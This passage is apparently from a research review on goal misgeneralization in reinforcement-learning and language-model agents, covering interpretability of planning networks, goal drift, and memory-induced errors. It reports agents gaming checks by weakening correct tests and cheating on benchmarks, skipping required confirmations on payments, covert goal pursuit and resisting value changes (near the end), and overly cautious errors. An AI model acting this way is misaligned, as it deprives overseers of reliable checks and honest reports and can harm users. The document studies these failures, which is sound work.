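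A short horizon might limit what an agent does with a wrong goal it has learned from a correct reward, but it would not help the training process identify the right goal. If designers applied MONA to the original Keys and Chests, for example, the overseer would approve of every key the agent collected, because every key in the training mazes was useful. The overseer would never encounter the surplus keys for which it should withhold approval. The method could even strengthen the agent's attraction to keys, because approval would directly reward collecting them. Farquhar and colleagues did not test a case like this.

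The training horizon also does not determine how far ahead the finished agent plans. MONA removes one incentive to learn long strategies, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with it may still carry them out, including reward hacks that its training did not directly encourage.

### Planners that check their targets

Better planning may also prevent some failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that plan by generating target states and choosing among them. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, and an agent that trusts them may follow a plan that cannot work.

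In the main test game, the agent crosses a grid with lava traps, picks up a sword and a shield in either order, and then fights a monster for the only reward. Because it cannot drop either item, an agent that has the sword cannot reach a state in which it has only the shield, but it might still plan to. About 5% of the generated targets were unreachable from the agent's current state in this way, and about 3% could never occur at all.

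Zhao added an evaluator, a small network that estimates the number of steps $D(s,g)$ from the current state $s$ to a target $g$. After each move to a new state $s'$, training adjusts the estimate towards

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g),$$

with $D=0$ once the agent reaches the target. If the agent can never reach it, the estimate keeps growing and the planner learns to reject the target. The evaluator has to practise on impossible targets too. If it saw only targets that the agent had reached in the same episode, it would have no examples of failure. Zhao therefore included newly generated targets and targets from other episodes.

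Zhao trained a planner called Skipper on 50 levels and tested it on 80 unfamiliar ones, repeating the experiment 20 times. With an evaluator to check its plans, Skipper chose impossible targets much less often and performed better in the unfamiliar levels. A second planner, LEAP, also improved. These results go against a simple version of the claim that more planning means more misgeneralization, since agents that checked their plans more carefully did better in new situations.

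LEAP also illustrates a risk of long plans, because it constructs a sequence of subgoals and a single impossible one can ruin the plan. Plans with an impossible subgoal became so much more common as subgoals were added that Zhao reported LEAP's results on a smaller grid. If 8% of targets were impossible and LEAP picked its subgoals independently at random, 34% of plans with five subgoals and 57% of plans with ten would include at least one impossible target. The real share could be higher, because a planner searches for short routes and an impossible target may look like a shortcut.

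Zhao argues that the evaluator reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. But the experiments measured impossible targets and success in the game, and they included no proxy goal that could replace the intended one. An agent that pursues the goal of defeating the monster but misjudges the route is making a prediction error. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the useless keys are easy to reach, so the evaluator would accept them as targets.

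### An experiment that would isolate planning demand

No published experiment seems to vary planning demand while keeping the proxy's correlation with the reward fixed. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether agents that can reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones, but does not include a proxy goal. It notes that a policy that acts at random behaves the same whether or not a planner divides its journey into stages, yet is poor at reaching even nearby goals. Consistent behaviour across short and long tasks therefore means little unless the agent is competent at the short ones.

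A suitable experiment could use mazes in which a chest is behind one, two, four or eight locked doors, with the key to each door behind the previous one. The chest would be red in 99% of training mazes. In the other 1%, it would be blue, and the maze would also contain a red box that gives no reward, behind the same number of doors. Opening either the chest or the box would end the episode. "Open the red thing" would then be an equally good proxy for opening the chest however many doors there were, and the agent would always lose the same reward by choosing the red box.

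Several other things would have to stay the same:

- **The number of moves.** Mazes with more doors would need shorter corridors. Otherwise, 200 million training steps would include 40,000 distinguishing episodes if each episode lasted 50 steps, but only 4,000 if each lasted 500.
- **The visibility of the proxy.** Red would have to be equally prominent in the network's input at every depth, since a more prominent proxy is easier to learn.
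- **Competence.** Agents will probably need more training to master mazes with more doors, and that training would also show them more blue chests. Researchers could compare agents after equal training and again at equal success rates in ordinary mazes. A difference that appeared both times would be hard to attribute to either.

Researchers would also have to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from lacking skill. Suppose that agents in one-door mazes open the chest 85% of the time and the red box 15% of the time. With eight doors, they open the chest 48% of the time, the red box 12% of the time, and neither 40% of the time. Wrong choices fall from 15% to 12% of all episodes, but rise from 15% to 20% of the episodes in which the agent opens something. Only the second comparison suggests that the need for more planning makes the wrong goal more likely.

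This design would miss one way planning demand could matter, because the proxy is a colour rather than a step in the task. A companion experiment could give the agent surplus keys and vary how many kinds of key the task requires, while keeping surpluses of each kind equally rare. If only this experiment showed an effect, the likely reason would be that longer tasks offer more intermediate steps to mistake for the goal. Neither experiment would show that the agents plan. An agent could get through eight doors without planning, by repeatedly fetching the nearest key and trying it on every door, so researchers would also have to examine what its network computes.

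## Looking inside trained networks for plans and goals

Several teams have looked for plans inside trained networks, mostly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on up to 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. The agents had no built-in game simulator or search procedure. The best type of network, DRC, has a memory laid out like the game's grid and updates it several times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfamiliar levels.

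Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the agents' behaviour. A planner should benefit from extra time, so they made the trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC agents did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty, but a simpler network with a memory did not improve.

They also compared agents trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. Those trained on 1,000 solved a smaller share even of their own training levels, perhaps because a larger set offers more easy levels to learn from before the hard ones. This is some evidence that variety makes agents more competent, but it doesn't establish that they plan, since a network could also use extra time to run more elaborate heuristics.

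### Probing and intervention

As a network runs, each of its units produces a number called an activation. A probe is a small separate model used to read some quantity from these activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations (an intervention) and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

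Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on a DRC agent. For every square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Neither fact is visible on the board, because both depend on what the agent does later. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for that square. It computed a score for each possible answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never),

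$$l_k=w_k\cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score was its prediction.

These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so they were not simply computing the solution from the board. Their predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it.

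Bush and colleagues intervened by adding a probe's weights to the activations, $g'=g+w_k$, which raises the score of answer $k$. They tested this in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random weights of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The tests covered 200 levels of each kind, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

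Bush and colleagues also examined the network at intervals during its first 50 million training steps. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only when the probes could decode its plans well. This makes it more likely that the plans explain the benefit Guez and colleagues observed.

### Information that the network holds but hardly uses

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, intervened on a DRC agent in much harder levels. Their edit raises a probe's score to a chosen level α and no further:

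$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights. If α is 30, a score of 12 rises to 30, and a score of 35 stays the same.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
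| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines how often a probe's predictions are right with how many of the real cases they identify. In the best case, success means that at least one alternative to the original move worked without immediately trapping a box.

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing the information it read rarely changed the agent's actions, so probing alone would have made that information look much more important than it was. Box directions did control behaviour, and the probe for them could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

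The agent also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although it lost 0.1 points of reward with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When they made the agent stand still for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They concluded that the agent had learned to delay irreversible pushes until it had a better plan.

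However, they found no record of how good each competing plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The following year brought a more detailed account. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that a DRC network had learned. Its memory has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, the number on a square indicates whether a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. The plan forms in four steps:

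1. The network marks possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and continues in a straight line where it can.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

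Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

The researchers also made the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, this edit kept the network from abandoning a blocked route in 85.1% of cases when applied to the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% when applied to the channels for moves in the near future.

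A network that generates routes, rejects some and chooses among the rest comes close to learned search as Hubinger and colleagues defined it. The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a stronger claim than the 2024 conclusion. The team also found the main components in four other networks it had trained independently.

The paper also helps explain why edits to the agent's own direction worked so well for Bush and colleagues and so poorly in the harder levels. The channels for the agent's path affect its moves only when it is not pushing a box. They mattered in Bush and colleagues' levels because the agent had to walk to the part of the board where the boxes were.

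Training found a search procedure here, although Hubinger and colleagues had suggested it might never do so if a half-built one brought no benefit. The mechanism for choosing between directions had appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. DRC's design may have helped, since its grid-shaped memory with repeated updates suits this procedure well, but Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a more conventional network without a memory.

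These results are good evidence that a varied, planning-heavy task can produce a network that plans, but much weaker evidence that *more* variety makes planning more likely, because both teams examined networks trained on the full set of levels. Probing agents trained on only 1,000 levels would show whether they plan less or just plan badly.

The 2025 paper also explains a capability failure. The network could not solve simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because its plans faded as the routes grew longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied some of its weights by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 by 25. The failure came from a limit on plan length, and correcting it did not require changing the network's goal.

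### Look-ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network trained to play chess well would learn something like a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker version of this idea on Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, but they studied the network alone, which is still a strong player, rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

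The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected the network's choice of move but not the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered board. This technique, called activation patching, measures how much the network's choice of move depends on the information held at that square.

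Here, move 1 is the player's next move, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's following move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where move 3 would end reduced the log odds of the correct move 1 by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the square where move 1 would end, or the square that differed on the altered board, also had large effects, as expected. Of the remaining 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

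Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of move 3 back to the square of move 1. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A probe predicted move 3 with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so their results show that it occurs but not how common it is. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

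Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ends up with little probability, to find out whether look-ahead breaks down or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors (general preferences for some moves over others) override look-ahead. This complicates Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that an agent with learned search will pursue its objective more reliably after a distribution shift, because a network can contain a search and still act on learned preferences.

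### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

The Sokoban and chess studies looked for plans that served a goal the researchers already knew. Langosco and colleagues had the harder task of finding out what their CoinRun agents valued after training with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. Each agent had a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, and an actor, which chose the moves. Since training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, the critic seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal.

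Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had evidently learned to assign high value to the end of the level.

They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor with the critic's goal would have stayed by the wall or come back to it. The critic's proxy was therefore to be at the wall, while the actor's was to move right.

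Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have mispredicted its behaviour. The coin even seems to have affected the actor and critic differently, since it slightly influenced where the agents went but not the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### A maze network with several goals

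Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network that controls a mouse in mazes with cheese. About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese's position. The mouse's behaviour changed when they replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. They also tried activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. From these tests, they concluded that the channels affect the mouse's decisions mostly by representing where the cheese is.

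This is fairly good evidence that researchers can find and edit part of what directs an agent. But the part they found tracks the cheese, which is the intended goal. The network does not always head for the cheese, and Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing several goals depending on the context, including reaching the top right corner.

Belrose and Pope doubt that AI systems store their goals separately from the skills that serve them. The cheese channels are some evidence against this view, because these channels are a small, identifiable part of the network with a specific influence on where the mouse goes. But the mouse's aim also depends on context, which supports the view, because a planner with one replaceable goal probably would not change its aim from maze to maze.

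### Has anyone found a planner with a wrong goal?

None of these studies identifies a network that plans towards a clearly wrong goal. The Sokoban network comes closest. It lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so a plan's value should depend on its length. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the channels that store the plan do not represent length as affecting its value. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because it builds routes square by square, so the shorter one tends to connect first.

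They showed this by placing two partly built routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each needed two more squares, but chose the shorter route when the longer one needed three more and the shorter one needed two.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference from the training reward benign. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6 points, whereas finishing a level adds 10. The preference made the network take the longer route only after they edited its memory, and both routes ended at the target. The preference is better described as a flaw in how the network ranks its plans than as a different goal.

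The CoinRun and maze agents pursue proxy goals, but the experiments do not show that they plan. A habit of moving right would take the CoinRun agent through the wall as reliably as a search would.

The way the Sokoban network plans would make a wrong goal fairly easy to see. Suppose every target in training stood beside a blue pillar, and the network learned to push boxes to pillars. If researchers then moved the pillars away from the targets, the path channels should show routes extending backwards from the pillars before the agent pushed any boxes.

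## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the earlier experiments each learned one kind of game. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, and people use them for tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Shah and colleagues reported an early case of goal misgeneralization in such a model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. After ten example dialogues with two unknowns each, Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it needlessly asked for the value of 6. Once the user answered "6", it gave the correct result, 8.

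The prompt also included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known. All ten examples fitted that instruction, but they also fitted "ask at least one question, then answer", because each had at least one unknown. Gopher still did the arithmetic correctly, so this was not a capability failure. The error arose without planning or reward, from only ten similar examples. It resulted in one unnecessary question. But an agent in the middle of a long task also has many similar examples in its context, namely its own earlier actions.

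### Why the intended goal is hard to state

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to give helpful and safe answers, partly through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences between answers or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. To turn the model into an agent, developers add a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, search the web and act on the results. Whoever deploys the agent sets a goal for the job in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the conversation.

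The intended goal and the training distribution are harder to pin down for a language-model agent than in CoinRun, where the goal was to get the coin and the training levels were a known set. The agent's reward changes between training stages, and the goal in its system prompt changes with each job. The constant goal is something like "do what the people in charge ask, within limits they would accept", which nobody has written down as a reward function. There is also far too much training text for anyone to read, so it is hard to tell whether a situation is new to the model.

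This makes cases hard to classify. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent that sends spam to maximize "email responses" as an example of goal misgeneralization. If the training reward counted responses, the reward was misspecified. The example would be goal misgeneralization only if the reward measured useful correspondence and the number of responses merely rose along with it.

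### Safe answers and unsafe actions

The most obvious shift for these agents is from answering questions to taking actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that much alignment training compares two written answers to one short prompt, while a deployed agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs and interacts with its surroundings over many steps. The paper cites an experiment in which a misaligned model, after standard training on human feedback, behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

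Training on chat alone cannot separate "behave safely" from "give safe answers in a chat", since both goals earn the same reward there. Their distinguishing share is zero, as it was for the coin and the end of the level. However, the model was misaligned before the safety training began, so the result shows that bad behaviour can persist in settings that safety training does not cover. It does not show that the safety training taught a wrong goal.

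*ClawSafety* (2026) summarizes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The training favoured insecure code, so the feedback was at fault. The misbehaviour did generalize beyond the training task, but this was not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the feedback was never correct. The finding also complicates the claim about variety, since very narrow training produced broad misbehaviour. However, the models had already gone through extremely varied pretraining, so the finding does not show what narrow training would do on its own.

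*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single system. Models refused harmful requests in text while carrying them out through tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent operates other software. The paper hypothesizes that writing text and choosing tools depend on partly separate processes inside the network, and that safety training has mostly shaped the first. In support, it reports that prompts that emphasized safety more produced more refusals in text but, in one comparison, did not significantly change the safety of tool calls in any of six models. Behaviour alone cannot confirm the hypothesis, and the probes and interventions that worked on the Sokoban networks would test it better.

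Safety training in the agentic setting itself seems to help. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness alone. The researchers expected the second stage to undo much of the first, but 84% of the safety gains remained. This is consistent with the maze agents, which kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. All four models had already undergone safety training before the experiment, yet the new safety training still had a large effect, which suggests that the earlier training had not fully carried over to the agentic setting.

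### Drift during long tasks

A language-model agent can also start with the right goal and later lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in their *Technical Report*. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal in the system prompt, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Stocks that served one goal went against the other. In each three-month time step, the agent could look up data and buy or sell stocks. News articles and emails from investors and staff pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch.

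To measure drift, they compared each run with a baseline run without such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline, and $\phi_e$ is the same share under test, then

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e).$$

An agent that put 90% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.3. A second score measured whether the agent failed to sell the wrong stocks it already owned.

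Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt only told them to maximize profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A reminder that profit was their only goal greatly reduced the drift. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which post-training rewards. Part of the drift may therefore have been towards goals the models had learned in training, and it is not obvious that the developers would object.

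A harder test resembles Keys and Chests. The system prompt set a final goal of reducing emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when that happened and switch goals. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, so profit had partly replaced the goal it was meant to serve. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already held.

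Longer tasks produced more drift, but length itself does not seem to be the cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one piece of text, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Agents apparently continued whatever pattern their earlier replies had set. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

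If they are right, the agents made Gopher's mistake on a larger scale. In most training conversations, a model's earlier replies probably follow the system prompt. "Follow the system prompt" and "carry on as before" would then earn almost the same reward, and the model could learn the second as a proxy goal. This would make drift a case of goal misgeneralization, but nobody has published the share of training conversations in which the two goals lead to different replies. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, not goals acquired in training.

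### Drift that newer models inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. They changed the score so that, for a fully invested fund, it equals the share of money currently in the wrong stocks, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero. Every model except GPT-4o mini resisted 30 steps of pressure almost perfectly. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal.

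| Test | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over a run that has drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without extended reasoning |
| Taking over after a 32-step first phase and a missed switch | GPT-5.1 only | Most other models |
| New goal in the system prompt after 15 steps with the old one | GPT-5 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |

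Many models that had been robust began to drift when they took over from another model, even though the planning problem stayed the same. This supports the idea that agents continue patterns. How closely models followed the system prompt did not explain why some drifted more than others. Qwen3-235B was among the most prone to drift, yet when a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, it followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family.

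Many of the drifting agents also correctly identified their goal. In the longest test, they put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered completely in other tests. But an agent that only partly follows its assigned goal does not follow any other goal well either, so it hardly meets Shah and colleagues' third condition. Some of the older agents are a better fit. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that differed from its instructions when asked at the end of a run what its goal was.

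Drift scores also measure obedience to instructions rather than harm. In a second environment, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank emergency patients by insurance status, while messages and patient deaths pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. An agent with a perfect score would have let uninsured patients wait in critical condition. The effect of taking over a run that had drifted depended heavily on the environment, so the trading results may not carry over to other tasks.

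### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, which gives them another way to carry a goal into the wrong situation. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for later. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a far more serious simulated task, such as changing a company's payments, where the agent would find a reason to ask first if it checked its surroundings.

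Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate was 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the kind of task. Although the notes came only from coding tasks, they raised the rate about as much in everyday tasks as in coding.

The notes usually left out the circumstances in which the user had spoken. An agent that shortens "do not ask before deleting old files" to "do not ask" will fail to ask in other situations where it should. Users also leave out limits when they speak loosely, but the agents rarely kept the limits that users did state. After a user asked for speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task, and most recorded speed as a standing goal.

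Better notes would not solve the whole problem, because full transcripts of the chores also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60% for these two models. Transcripts had much less effect than notes when the agent faced a single decision. But when Sonnet 4.6 worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts. Repetitive multi-step work may make agents less likely to stop and check, but the earlier review also gave the agent a reason to trust the batch. Neither the single decisions nor the batches required much planning.

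In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests in ten sessions. The program was always correct and the test always wrong, so changing the test was the right fix. Liang and colleagues then tried the reverse case, in which the program had a broken safeguard, such as one that gave unknown users administrator rights, and the test correctly caught it. The notes led agents to weaken the test. On a separate benchmark, in which an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes of this kind raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5.

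These results fit Shah and colleagues' definition better than most cases of drift do. Agents without notes almost always asked first, so they were clearly capable of doing the right thing. The agents received correct feedback on the chores, then competently pursued the lesson where it no longer applied. Every chore supported the overbroad lesson as well as the narrow one, so the distinguishing share was zero. But the agents learned through their notes, with no change to the network, so the experiments show how agents generalize from a few examples rather than which goals training gives them.

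### Are the errors systematic or scattered?

If demanding tasks produce planners with wrong goals, an agent that fails at such a task should tend to fail in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether this happens. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

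Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

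Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more scattered.

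Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, a simple stand-in for learned search. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably, which is the opposite of what someone worried about goal misgeneralization would expect.

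Reports on long tasks suggest the same conclusion. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of strange behaviour, from which it seldom recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context was. They look like capability failures, because an agent in such a loop no longer achieves anything.

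### What a scattered error leaves open

In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's incoherence measure gives only a proportion, so a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would still be good news, because any wrong goal such a model pursued would differ from one run to the next.

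The objection matters a great deal for planning-heavy tasks, because the systematic part of the error can grow while its share shrinks. These invented figures show how:

| Task | Total error | Share due to variance | Error due to variance | Error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Long | 0.50 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The errors on the long task are more scattered, but the systematic error is also two and a half times as large. A commenter on the post argued that people and machines both make more mistakes on complex tasks, so the share of error due to variance will rise unless consistent misbehaviour rises just as fast.

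*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the extra scatter in longer attempts might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Another commenter noted that acting unpredictably is the best strategy in some games but would count as incoherence under the paper's measure.

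One of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure of whether errors agree across repeated attempts. The same author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the results on model size were complicated, but he defended the main finding, a link between task length and scattered errors, as extremely robust.

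A more serious problem is that the benchmarks included few situations designed so that pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy would lead to different actions. If a CoinRun agent were tested only with the coin in its usual place, its occasional failures would probably look scattered by this measure, and its systematic error would show up only when the coin was moved. Hägele and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes on long tasks, but only weak evidence about what agents do when the intended goal and a proxy conflict.

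Errors with different causes can also lean in the same direction. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined a poker-playing agent based on a Claude Haiku model. About 38% of its errors came from misjudged odds, 33% from failing to apply a rule it had just stated correctly, and the rest from borderline cases, but almost all the errors were too cautious. In a second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules made up only 8% of the errors, so the mix of causes varies between models. An overly cautious agent need not have caution as a goal, but if a task required boldness, its caution would do as much damage as if it did.

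*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes sorting such failures by whether the agent lost track of a crucial fact, failed to look for it, or knew it and acted badly anyway. Researchers could repeat the fact just before the decision, or give the agent an easy way to ask about it, and see which failures remain. The author expects few to remain but has not run the test. The categories can also overlap, as with Liang and colleagues' agents, which failed to look because of a rule they had adopted.

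### Harmful strategies in constructed scenarios

Other researchers build scenarios that give an agent a motive and an opportunity to do harm. Arike and colleagues cite two such results. Meinke and colleagues (2024) showed that leading models can covertly pursue a goal that conflicts with their developers' wishes when the prompt strongly emphasizes that goal. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being prompted to.

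This behaviour is strategic and could cause serious harm in some circumstances. But when the prompt insists on a goal, the goal comes from the prompt. Training may have contributed a more general fault: the model learned to "achieve the stated goal" when its developers wanted it to "achieve it by acceptable means". Both would earn the same reward in any training task that offered no tempting shortcut. Greenblatt and colleagues' result is better evidence of a goal acquired in training, because the prompt did not supply one. Even there, the developers might have intended the model to have that goal, and the model then defended it too strongly.

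The remedy for drift may make this problem worse. Reminding the trading agents that only profit mattered kept them from drifting, but it could also encourage an agent to ignore every other consideration. Menon and colleagues add that difficulty holding a goal through a long task currently limits what a deceptive agent could achieve, so agents that resist drift could be more dangerous if their goal is wrong.

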